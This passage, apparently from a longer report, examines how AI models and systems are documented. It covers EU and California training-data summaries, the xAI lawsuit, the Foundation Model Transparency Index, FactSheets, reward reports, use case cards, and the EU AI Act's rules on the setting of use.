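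Naming the use is just as hard. Developers can work out that lighting and age might matter for a smile detector, but they can't list the factors for every job a language model might do. They tend to describe a language model's abilities so broadly that the description excludes nothing. Earlier editions of the index by Wan and colleagues gave companies credit for vague statements, such as that a model was capable of "text generation", but the researchers later decided that these were no use to anyone.

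The European Union and California both require developers of general-purpose models to publish information about their training data. The laws mainly concern where the data came from and who has rights in it.

### The European summary of training content

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. The form is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, and developers of free and open-source models must complete it too.

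Developers first identify the model, any model they built it from, and the date it reached the EU market. They then tick the kinds of data they used and one of three size ranges for each kind. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the amount of text used to train two models in that range could differ by a factor of 10,000.

Most of the form is about sources, and the required detail depends on the kind of source:

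- For public datasets, developers name and link each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, and describe the rest in general terms.
- For data licensed from copyright holders, they state only that they have such licences and whether the data are text, images, audio or video.
- For other private datasets, they give names only if the use of the dataset is already publicly known.
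- For web pages they collected themselves, they give the dates, the kinds of site and the names of their collecting software. They also list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For data from their own users, they name the services that supplied it.
- For the output of other AI models, they name those models if they are on the market.
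- For anything else, including data that paid workers labelled, they write a description.

A final part covers how developers respected website owners' refusals to have their content used, and how they removed illegal material.

One field is for the languages in the data, "focusing in particular on EU official languages". Another is for national, regional or demographic characteristics, but developers need to complete it only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. A developer that never looked into who wrote its data could therefore leave this field empty. English is an official EU language, so developers would probably enter "English" in the language field without mentioning whether any of the data was in Nigerian English.

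The hospital in Abuja might learn more from the list of domains. Its staff could search the list for Nigerian newspapers and addresses ending in ".ng". But they would not learn how much text came from each site, and a social network counts as one domain however many countries its users live in.

The biggest omission is the curation rationale, which Bender and Friedman considered most important for datasets too large to read. The European Commission leaves out most of it to keep secret "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Developers also don't have to give the proportions of their sources, so the language field could look the same whether Hausa makes up one page in a hundred of the training data or one in ten million.

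The form has no field for where a model is used. The Commission hopes that firms building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse its data are and to avoid discrimination, but the form is much more useful to copyright holders. A newspaper can check the list for its website, while a firm planning a telephone helpline for elderly Bavarians may learn only that the data include German.

Few developers published their summaries quickly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five after an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models. The duty had applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers faced no penalty at the time of the search because the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026. Fines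 can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Blankvoort and colleagues also drew up 242 checks for grading the summaries, such as whether an entry is complete and whether people can find and understand the document. They judge usefulness mainly by whether readers can exercise their legal rights. A summary could therefore do very well on these checks without helping a hospital choose between two models.

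### What firms that build on a model receive

The AI Act also requires developers to share information that the public doesn't see. Annex XII lists what they must give to firms that build a general-purpose model into their own products. The list includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be built into, the acceptable use policy, the technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models contains a model documentation form for recording this information. The form shows which items go to these firms and which go only to the authorities.

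This is closer to what a deployer needs than the public summary, because it covers use as well as origin. However, it again covers only the use that the developer has in mind. The developer also has to give the information only to firms that build products with the model, so a hospital that buys a finished transcription tool has no right to it under this provision. Developers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt, so firms that build on those models get only the public summary and whatever the developer chooses to add.

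### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data before making such a system available to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 topics. The table compares them with the European form, using the subjects that a data statement covers.

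| Subject | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and main websites; little on licensed data | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Dates | Collection period for web pages; latest date of any data | Collection period; date of first use |
| Reasons for selection | General approach, if the developer used only part of a large public dataset | What the data do for the system; why the developer cleaned or processed them |
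| Languages | General description, mainly of EU languages | No separate topic |
| Speakers | Demographic features, where readily available | Whether the data include personal information |
| Annotators | General description of data that people labelled | No separate topic |
| Setting of use | No field | No separate topic |

California's remaining topics include the number of data points, copyright and the use of synthetic data. The topic of what the data do for the system comes closest to covering the system's use, but a developer could answer that the data help the system understand and produce language, which is true of every language model.

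In *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the law firm Crowell & Moring points out that AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own. According to Popular AI, the state would probably have to rely on its general unfair competition law to enforce it.

OpenAI's disclosure shows how little detail a developer may choose to give. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources (public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data) and says that collection began around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also names broad groups.

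The data statement for the hate-speech tweets is far more informative than OpenAI's categories. It gives the search terms, the dates and the ethnicity of most of the expert annotators, and a reader can predict particular errors from these details. OpenAI's categories would fit almost any large language model, so they can't help anyone choose between two models. A data statement would add most to the entry for "human trainers". Their judgements influence how a model answers, so it matters who they are, as it did for the annotators of the tweets.

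Both laws can also apply to organisations that adapt a model. In California, anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use counts as a developer, and fine-tuning (further training on new data) can be enough. A hospital that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own leaflets and offered it to patients might therefore have to publish a summary. In the EU, an organisation that changes a model enough to become its provider describes only the data it added. The hospital's summary would come from where the system is used, but it would cover the leaflets and not the patients. A hospital that uses a model unchanged doesn't have to publish a summary.

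### The court case and the arguments about secrecy

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, the federal judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably a form of commercial speech, which the government has more freedom to regulate.

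The judge declined to block the law and criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). But he saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and no court has yet settled whether the law is constitutional.

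xAI's case centres on trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports the company's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", and that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. This is plausible, because choosing data is one of the main ways a developer can improve a model, but it is less convincing as an objection to AB 2013. California replies that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal, and it is hard to see what a competitor could learn from a summary like OpenAI's.

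Wan and colleagues think copyright litigation also discourages companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one lawsuit for $1.5 billion in 2025, and Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports three suits accusing Grok's makers of training on pirated books. The risk of being sued doesn't justify withholding this information. The EU wants the training-data summary it requires to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so some additional claims would mean that the summary was working.

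The argument from scale is stronger, at least for descriptions of people. No developer could find out the age and native language of everyone who wrote a web page. But software can estimate which languages a huge collection contains. It may miss some dialects, as the language identifiers did with Nigerian tweets. A developer can also describe the people it pays to label data or rate answers, because there are far fewer of them and it can ask them.

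On the other side, a group of AI researchers and two organisations told the appeals court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", where test questions appear in the training data and inflate the model's scores. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* argues that companies using AI to hire people can't judge their legal risk without some openness about training data, and mentions that there is already a lawsuit over such tools.

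The critics are right that buyers need to know more, but summaries at this level of detail would not tell them what they need. An employer who reads that a model learned from "public material" still does not know whether it treats applicants fairly. Results for different groups of applicants, and for different languages and dialects, would be much more useful and would reveal little about how the developer chose its data. Model cards were supposed to contain such results, but neither the EU summary nor AB 2013 includes them.

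### What companies disclose

The leading laboratories also publish safety documents. OpenAI and Anthropic release system cards with their major models, which describe the whole system, including the safeguards around the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how much these companies disclose about testing compared with data and use.

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points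 on average.

The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and some had become stricter. But a few companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training.

The table shows the percentage of points scored in the areas most relevant here. The scores are for each company's main model in May 2025 and count all its public information, not only its system card.

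| Area | Average of 13 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 100% |
| Properties of the data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Measures against risks | 37% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
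| Usage data | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Who uses the model, and in what products | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 86% |

Anthropic and OpenAI did fairly well on risks and the measures they take against them, but neither earned a point for the properties of its data, such as size, languages and subject areas. Judging by the scores, IBM was the only company that clearly earned the point for languages, though Writer, which sells AI to businesses, may have too. The large laboratories therefore published less about the languages in their training data than Bender and Friedman wanted for a dataset of a few thousand tweets.

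The low scores for capabilities are a little misleading, because 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. They lost points mainly because few gave enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much the test material overlapped with the training data. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

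IBM scored 95 overall, so trade secrets and lawsuits don't make detailed disclosure impossible. But its example may not apply to the leading laboratories. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a small sum in this industry, and it probably has less to lose if a competitor copies its choice of data. It also sells mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave the four companies that do so about five times as many points as the others for openness about data, computing power and other resources. Perhaps business customers insist on knowing more. If so, a large hospital group might get answers that a member of the public would not.

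The high scores for acceptable use policies show little about where a model is used. All 13 companies published which uses they permit and prohibit. A hospital can learn from such a policy whether a particular use is prohibited, but not whether the model will understand its patients.

Information about actual use was much scarcer. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Anthropic disclosed the most among the large laboratories, with an analysis of a million conversations and a study of the work people do with its model Claude. Unlike a statement of intended use, both show what people did, but they describe users as a whole, so a hospital would still have to find out how its own staff use the model.

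IBM and Writer, the two companies with the highest scores for usage data, disclosed that they lack important information about how much their customers use the models and for what. Under the index, a company can get the point for an admission like this if it names who does have the information, in this case the deployers.

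## FactSheets and reward reports: documents for systems that change in use

The way people use a system can change after its release, sometimes because of the system itself. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) criticized fairness research for concentrating on pre-existing bias, which statistics can often find in a dataset. It argued that developers have to study the setting where people will use the system to deal with technical and emergent bias.

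They trace technical bias to choices developers make in turning data into a model: how to measure something, which features and type of model to use, what to treat as the label, and which errors to avoid most. For example, a developer who wants to predict crime may have only arrest records, which may reflect crime more accurately in some groups than in others. This argument is slightly overstated, because a good datasheet would mention that the labels are arrests. But readers would still need to know how the local police work to tell which crimes the records leave out.

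Dobbe and colleagues explain emergent bias as a result of feedback. In their model, a decision-maker acts on an environment, observes the result, and may use it to update the software used for the next decision. In predictive policing, for example, a police department sends patrols to the parts of a city where the software predicts crime. The patrols make arrests there, and the software counts those arrests as further evidence of crime.

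### A loop in police patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calculates the long-term effect of this loop in a simplified city with two areas and one officer. It models the software as an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the software draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

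Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would receive about 52% of them. In the long run B receives all of them, because every black ball makes another visit to B more likely and only visits can add balls. If the two crime rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split whose probabilities depend on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so the software has no tendency to divide patrols evenly.

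Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. By their formula, B would receive about 54% of the patrols if reported and discovered crimes counted equally, and about 62% if discovered crimes had nine times the weight. Both figures assume that residents of the two areas are equally likely to report a crime. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that residents seldom report, which probably include many drug offences. Ensign and colleagues cite a 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, in which a commercial product's method kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

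A description of the original dataset can't reveal this problem. Even if the urn started with 10 red balls and 11 black ones, in proportion to the crime rates, and a datasheet truthfully reported that the data represented both areas fairly, the patrols would still all end up in B. Updating the datasheet every month would make matters worse, since the growing number of crimes recorded in B would seem to confirm the predictions. To foresee the loop, a reader needs to know that the records come from patrols, which a datasheet should mention, and that the software will decide where the patrols go, which is a fact about its use.

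### FactSheets

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for a whole AI service, meaning software that customers reach over the internet. A speech translation service, for instance, may combine models for recognising, translating and producing speech. IBM's researchers chose to document the whole service because that is what customers use, and because components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A FactSheet for DiseaseAlert should have included the language identifier, provided its supplier shared the information.

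FactSheets are modelled on suppliers' declarations. In both, the supplier runs the tests and publishes the results voluntarily. But suppliers' declarations refer to an existing standard, and AI services had none. Arnold and colleagues accept that FactSheets will become meaningful only once suppliers, customers and others agree on standards. Their two sample FactSheets describe fictitious services.

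FactSheets were meant from the start to have several versions. Any change to the service prompts a new FactSheet version, and suppliers can add test results but never remove them. A customer could therefore find out which version of the service was running on a given day and how it had performed in tests. However, a change in the customer's circumstances doesn't prompt a new version, so if a hospital starts using the service for a different group of patients, the FactSheet stays the same.

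Arnold and colleagues doubted that a single list of questions could suit every industry. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) later made FactSheets for nearly two dozen models and concluded in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* that "one size does not fit all". They recommend that a team first ask future readers what they need and developers what they can supply. The team then drafts a template, tries to fill it in, asks the developers to fill it in too, and tests the result on readers before starting again for another audience.

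Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, studied a healthcare AI organisation that tried this method on four models, including one that predicts the risk of death during a hospital stay. Six employees took part, and each spent 6 to 24 hours on a model. One employee skipped the conversations with readers to save time, and the team then had to rewrite much of the document. The template they developed has fields for the conditions in which a model performs poorly and for when to stop using it.

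Nine of the ten readers preferred the FactSheets to the earlier documentation, but they belonged to the organisation that made the models, and the researchers were evaluating a method they had helped to design, which weakens this evidence. The readers' complaints are more informative. Two readers wanted to know where the model was already deployed, and one of them also wanted customers' feedback and a history of evaluations. A third wanted results for particular customers. So even readers inside the organisation couldn't learn from the FactSheets how the models were performing in use.

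### Reward reports

Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Sarah Dean, two of Dobbe's co-authors, later developed the reward report, a document for systems with feedback. The white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) presented the idea, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provided a template with four examples. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Gilbert and colleagues argue that any system behaves somewhat like this if its developers keep retraining it on data from its own use. They therefore want the report to record what the system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, and what would show that the designers were wrong.

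The most instructive example in "Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" is a hypothetical deployment of Project Flow, a real research project on traffic control. In the example, software sends recommended lanes and speeds to self-driving cars near a motorway exit between Oakland and Berkeley to reduce stop-and-go traffic around them.

| Section of the report | What the writer records | Entry for the motorway exit |
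|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and since when | Caltrans, California's transport department, since January 2021 |
| Optimisation intent | What the system optimises, what else its owners monitor, known failures | Optimised: steady speed, safe gaps, no collisions. Only monitored: congestion and the number of vehicles that get through |
| Institutional interface | Agencies and people affected, and how they can object | Oakland and Berkeley can contest the system's performance every six weeks |
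| Implementation | Algorithm, data, retraining | Retraining at least every six weeks |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release | Simulated traffic; comparison with traffic before the system |
| Maintenance | When to revise the report, and a log of changes | After each regular meeting, and after events such as a collision or a new city ordinance |

At each step, the reward starts at 25 points. It falls by one point for every metre per second that traffic is above or below 25 metres per second (about 55 miles per hour), and by a tenth of a point for every second that a controlled car's gap is short of one second. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one controlled car follows half a second too closely, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.05, or 19.95. The calculation includes no measure of conditions on the streets beyond the exit.

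The log of changes then tells the following story:

- In February 2021, the system performs worse than it did in simulation. The developers lengthen the simulated stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain the software.
- In April, officials notice that the system holds up diesel vehicles. They start to monitor these vehicles separately but leave the system alone, since accidents and drivers' complaints haven't increased.
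- In May, they note that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit, and again change nothing.
- In June, residents near the neighbouring city of Emeryville complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials consult the log, identify the cause and set up a task force.

A new model card for each version would probably have missed this, because in June the system was still meeting its targets. The log helped officials find the cause quickly, since they had been recording diesel traffic for two months, but it didn't prevent the harm. In May they knew that the diesel vehicles had left the exit, and apparently nobody asked where they had gone. Emeryville wasn't represented at the regular meetings, so its residents had to complain before anyone paid attention. The latest version of the report still has no solution. Gilbert and colleagues invented this example, so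 it isn't evidence that a log works, but it seems a realistic picture of how officials might use one.

The conditions for revising the report are its most useful addition to the earlier formats. For the motorway exit, they include a new kind of vehicle, a new ordinance and a large turnover of staff in the cities' public works departments. These are all changes in the application context, and any of them could happen without a change to the software.

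Two of the other examples describe systems that the public could use. The report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, has a log of real changes from 1997 to 2015 that Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed from a published history. In 2014, for instance, the site stopped requiring new users to rate 15 films, after finding that this took them almost seven minutes on average and that one in eight gave up. The log for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, was nearly empty because Meta had not updated the chatbot by January 2023. Meta had also not made public how often it would retrain the chatbot, or specified what kind of controversy would lead it to revise the system. These gaps are worth recording because they show that the public could not know when Meta would act on a problem.

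The examples are weak evidence of adoption because they show only that researchers can fill in the template, in BlenderBot's case with help from Meta's team. Gilbert and colleagues also set up a public repository where others can contribute reports. Keeping a report up to date for years is much harder than writing one, and an organisation would have to pay someone to do it.

### Cards that software writes at each build

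*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Red Hat, proposes reducing the work of documentation by having software generate a system card whenever developers build a new version of a system. For the large laboratories' system cards, by contrast, people do much of the writing. Under the proposal, each stage of the build saves facts such as the version of a model, its test results and its safety filters. A script combines these with a template to produce a web page and a file that other software can read. A company could then automatically block a release if, for example, the card lists a hazard without stating what anyone has done about it.

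This should work well for facts about the software. A card generated by the build is less likely to name the wrong version of a model than one that somebody typed from memory. It may not capture changes in the setting, though, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues' own scenario suggests. Users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerously wrong medical advice by asking about celebrities' wellness trends. The company notices a jump in complaints and poor ratings, investigates, gives the hazard a number and strengthens the filters. The next build produces a card that lists the hazard and the fix. Until then, the existing card describes the software correctly but omits the danger, because only the users' behaviour has changed.

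Monitoring software can detect some changes in the setting if they leave traces in the data. In Abuja, DiseaseAlert could have counted the posts its language identifier discarded and raised an alarm when the share was high. But somebody would have had to think of counting them, and then read some to find out what was wrong. Other changes leave no trace that the system can record. The sensors at the motorway exit could not have detected lorries in Emeryville, and a transcription program can't detect whether nurses have stopped checking its transcripts.

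IBM's researchers seem to have reached a similar view. In 2018, Arnold and colleagues expected software to produce nearly the entire FactSheet, but two years later Richards and colleagues wrote that some facts can come only from a knowledgeable person.

By June 2026, Red Hat had published seven system cards for its own products, most of them assistants for people who manage computer systems. These cards may not be generated automatically. When the company announced the first, for a chatbot on its customer website, it described automatic generation as something for the future. Red Hat runs that chatbot itself, so it can see what customers ask and how they rate the answers. A supplier whose customers run the software on their own computers may see none of this, and could keep its card up to date without knowing that a customer had started using the product for something new.

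## Use case cards and the EU AI Act's rules on the setting of use

A supplier that never sees its customers can still state what it built a product for, and under the EU's AI Act this statement has legal consequences. The Act regulates most AI systems according to their "intended purpose", meaning the use the developer has in mind, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The instructions, advertising and technical documentation all count as evidence of this purpose. Depending on the purpose, the Act bans a system, treats it as high-risk, requires some transparency towards the people who interact with it, or leaves it alone.

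In *Use case cards*, Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2023), several of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a document for describing an AI system's intended purpose. They based the card on drafts of the AI Act from 2021 and 2022. They compared seven earlier formats, including model cards and FactSheets, and found that none had a place to record the type of product or whether the AI is a safety component, both of which help determine the risk level.

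### A card for a scene narrator

A use case is one thing somebody does with a system to reach a goal, such as getting a description of a room. A use case card documents a use instead of a model because the same model can be used in very different products. An object detector, for example, can recognise pedestrians for a car or count people at a demonstration.

The main example is a phone app for people with impaired vision. The user wears goggles with a camera and presses a button at the right temple. The app then describes the scene aloud, including the furniture, the exit and any people it recognises.

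| Field | What the writer records | Entry for the scene narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Context of use and scope, in at most 100 words each; UN development goals that the use supports | Describes the surroundings to a user who has installed the app and registered some familiar faces |
| Type of product | One of 20 types, such as toy or medical device | Software |
| Safety component | Yes or no | No |
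| Application areas | One or more areas from a list | Social assistance; remote biometric identification |
| Primary actor | Whoever starts the interaction | The person with impaired vision |
| Stakeholders | Other people with an interest in the use | Strangers nearby; registered friends, relatives and carers |
| Main course | The steps, in order | Detect objects and people, read text, identify familiar faces, produce speech |
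| Extensions | What can go wrong, and the response | If the picture is poor, ask for another |
| Open issues | Unsolved problems and foreseeable misuse | Only for people with impaired vision; the developer keeps no pictures and does no marketing with them |

The accompanying diagram uses the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation in software design for more than 25 years. A rectangle marks the boundary of the system, stick figures outside it represent people or other systems, and ovals inside it represent use cases, with blue for those that involve AI and white for the rest. In the narrator's diagram, lines connect the main oval, "describe scene", to others for tasks such as reading text and identifying people. Drawing it led Hupont and colleagues to notice two groups who never use the app: strangers who happen to be in the picture, and friends whose faces the user has registered.

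Three fields on the card determine the risk level. A system is high-risk if the product falls under certain EU safety laws, if the AI is a safety component, or if an application area is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The narrator app is ordinary software, and Hupont and colleagues argue that it assists users without protecting their safety. Social assistance isn't on the list, but remote biometric identification is, and the app does this when it tells the user that John is on the left. That alone makes the app high-risk, and a developer would have to remove face recognition to avoid the classification.

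It is useful to learn this from a short form before building anything. But the risk level follows from legal categories, which can miss obvious dangers. Without face recognition, the narrator would count as low-risk even if a blind person relied on it to find the stairs. The rule on safety components has since changed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended rule, software that only makes a product more convenient is not a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health or safety is. A narrator that misses a staircase could arguably count as a safety component.

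The card's main course improves on the earlier formats by giving workflow its own field. The narrator's entry under open issues is less convincing. Hupont and colleagues want writers to record foreseeable misuse there, but the entry consists mostly of promises by the developer.

### Design and testing

Two legal experts on the AI Act and three scientific officers, all from the Commission, designed the card with an outside UML specialist in a two-day workshop. They began with a standard UML table and added four fields: type of product, safety component, application area and development goals. They then filled in five cards, for the narrator, a smart camera, a music recommender, a driver attention monitor, and software that detects cheating in exams.

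Eleven scientists who contribute to EU digital policy then read three of the finished cards and answered a questionnaire. The scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| Own knowledge of the AI Act | 3.27 |
| Own knowledge of UML | 2.36 |
| How easy the cards are to understand | 4.09 |
| Level of detail (3 means "adequate") | 3.00 |
| Importance of the diagram | 3.45 |
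| How well the card relates to the AI Act | 4.18 |
| Whether it helps to assess the risk level | 3.82 |

Five of the eleven participants thought an important field was missing, and three would have removed a field. Some couldn't tell the "system" from the "use cases", and the whole diagram depends on that distinction.

These scores show that specialists found the cards readable, but not that the cards work, because none of the eleven had to fill one in or work out a risk level that the researchers could compare with a lawyer's answer. Nobody from an organisation that uses such systems took part either, although a school or a transport company would know best whether a card's main course resembles what its staff do.

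### Data that fit the setting

The cheating-detection software is a good example for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which cover several uses in education. As Hupont and colleagues describe it, the software monitors students through a camera during an exam. It looks for other people, books and phones, checks faces and voices for impersonation, and flags suspicious behaviour such as talking or unusual eye movements. Instructors receive the alerts and decide what to do.

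The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current wording of the rules on data. Under paragraph 4, datasets must take into account, as far as the intended purpose requires, the features of "the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the developer intends the system to be used. For exam software, the geographical setting might be the countries where universities will buy it. The contextual setting could be a shared bedroom instead of an exam hall, and the behavioural setting could include students who look away from the screen when they think. The functional setting might depend on whether an alert goes to an instructor or ends the exam.

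Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act links dataset documentation to the setting of use by requiring developers to compare their data with that setting before they sell the system. Bender and Friedman's data statement describes the data but leaves the comparison to readers. Under Article 10(4), a developer whose recordings all show students alone in quiet, well-lit rooms would have to consider whether those rooms match the homes where students will sit the exam.

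Other parts of the article cover much of what datasheets cover. Developers must address the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and what the data are supposed to measure. They must also look for bias, especially where a system's output influences its later input. That would include cases where police patrols produce the records used to decide where to send the next patrols.

The developer defines the setting, which is a weakness here just as it is with intended use on a model card. A company that sells to universities across Europe can describe the setting as "remote examinations in higher education", and its data may fit that description well but fit a particular university badly. "Take into account" is also a vague standard, because it sets no minimum for how many students in shared rooms the data must include.

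### What authorities and deployers receive

The Act divides the written record among three documents, with different authors and readers.

| Document | Author | Recipient | Contents on origin and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Developer | Authorities and certification bodies | Datasheets on the training data; intended purpose; accuracy for particular groups |
| Instructions for use | Developer | Deployer | Intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight |
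| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Some deployers | Authority | Processes, people affected, risks, oversight, complaints |

The technical documentation is the most detailed. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to include, where relevant, "datasheets" on where the training data came from, how the developer selected them, and how people labelled them. The word may come from Gebru and colleagues' proposal. Annex IV has no separate item on who the annotators were, so a developer could describe the labelling procedure for "suspicious" behaviour without mentioning whose idea of suspicion the labels express. It does require accuracy figures for particular groups, which developers were supposed to provide voluntarily in model cards. The European Commission's *Article 11* allows smaller companies to supply all this in a simplified form, which certification bodies must accept.

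Universities receive the instructions for use instead of this file. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to be clear and comprehensive and, where appropriate, to report performance for particular groups and relevant facts about the data. Still, the people who run the exam get a shorter account of the data than the full one given to officials who have never seen the exam. Perhaps a large university could negotiate for more.

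The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and report to the developer and the authorities. They must tell people when a high-risk system from the Act's list is helping to make decisions about them. They must also make sure that any input they control suits the system's intended purpose, but this duty covers little of the input in exams taken at home, because the students choose the room and own the camera.

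The fundamental rights impact assessment is the closest thing in the Act to a record of application context written by someone who knows the place. Public bodies and private providers of public services must write one before they first use most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. So must companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The public services include education, healthcare, social services and housing (Recital 96).

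The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things to describe. For exam software, a university might write:

- the process: remote exams, with alerts that go to two instructors;
- the period and frequency: three weeks, twice a year;
- the people affected: students, and anyone who shares their rooms;
- the risks: false accusations, for example against students with a tic or those who look after small children;
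- the human oversight: an instructor watches the recording before acting on an alert;
- the measures if harm occurs: a second exam and an appeals committee.

Under Article 27, deployers must use the developer's instructions when they assess the risks, so a university could compare the accuracy figures with its own list of people affected. If the instructions give no results for students with disabilities, the university could notice this before the first exam. The deployer sends the result to an authority and must update the assessment when it considers that something has changed. The EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire for the assessment. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers can reuse parts of the privacy assessment that data protection law already requires. This saves work, but a privacy assessment may contain little about whether instructors have time to watch the recordings.

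### Machine-readable cards

*AI Cards* (2024) proposes documenting a use of an AI system in two versions, one for people and one for software. The version for people gives an overview of the system, its context of use and its risks. The version for software records the same kind of information in Semantic Web formats, which give each term a fixed meaning that programs in different organisations can share. The paper's example is a system for supervising students in exams.

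Suppose a card's entries give the domain as education, the purpose as detecting cheating, and the people under observation as students. A program could compare these entries with the Act's list and report that the system is high-risk. If lawmakers changed the list, an authority could rerun the comparison on thousands of cards in minutes. A developer could also send its entries to a university, whose software would add them to the university's records. In 2024 none of this was reliable with free text, though language models have since made a fixed format less important.

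As with the files that NeurIPS requires, a program can't check whether the entries are true. The researchers also plan tools that would generate cards from existing documents, but the cards would lack any information missing from those documents.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposes four cards, on the use case, the data, the model and its operation. On the use case card, developers must describe how people did the task before AI and justify why a solution without AI isn't good enough. The other formats neglect this question. The Act doesn't require the justification, but it came up in discussions with several certification bodies. For exam software, developers would have to explain why students can't sit the exam in a hall, which depends more on the university than on the software.

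### Which rules apply in December 2026

None of the duties for high-risk systems described above apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before most were due to take effect. The table combines the dates in the Omnibus with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First bans; staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 |
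| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Openness about chatbots and AI-generated content, with some later deadlines | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as education, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
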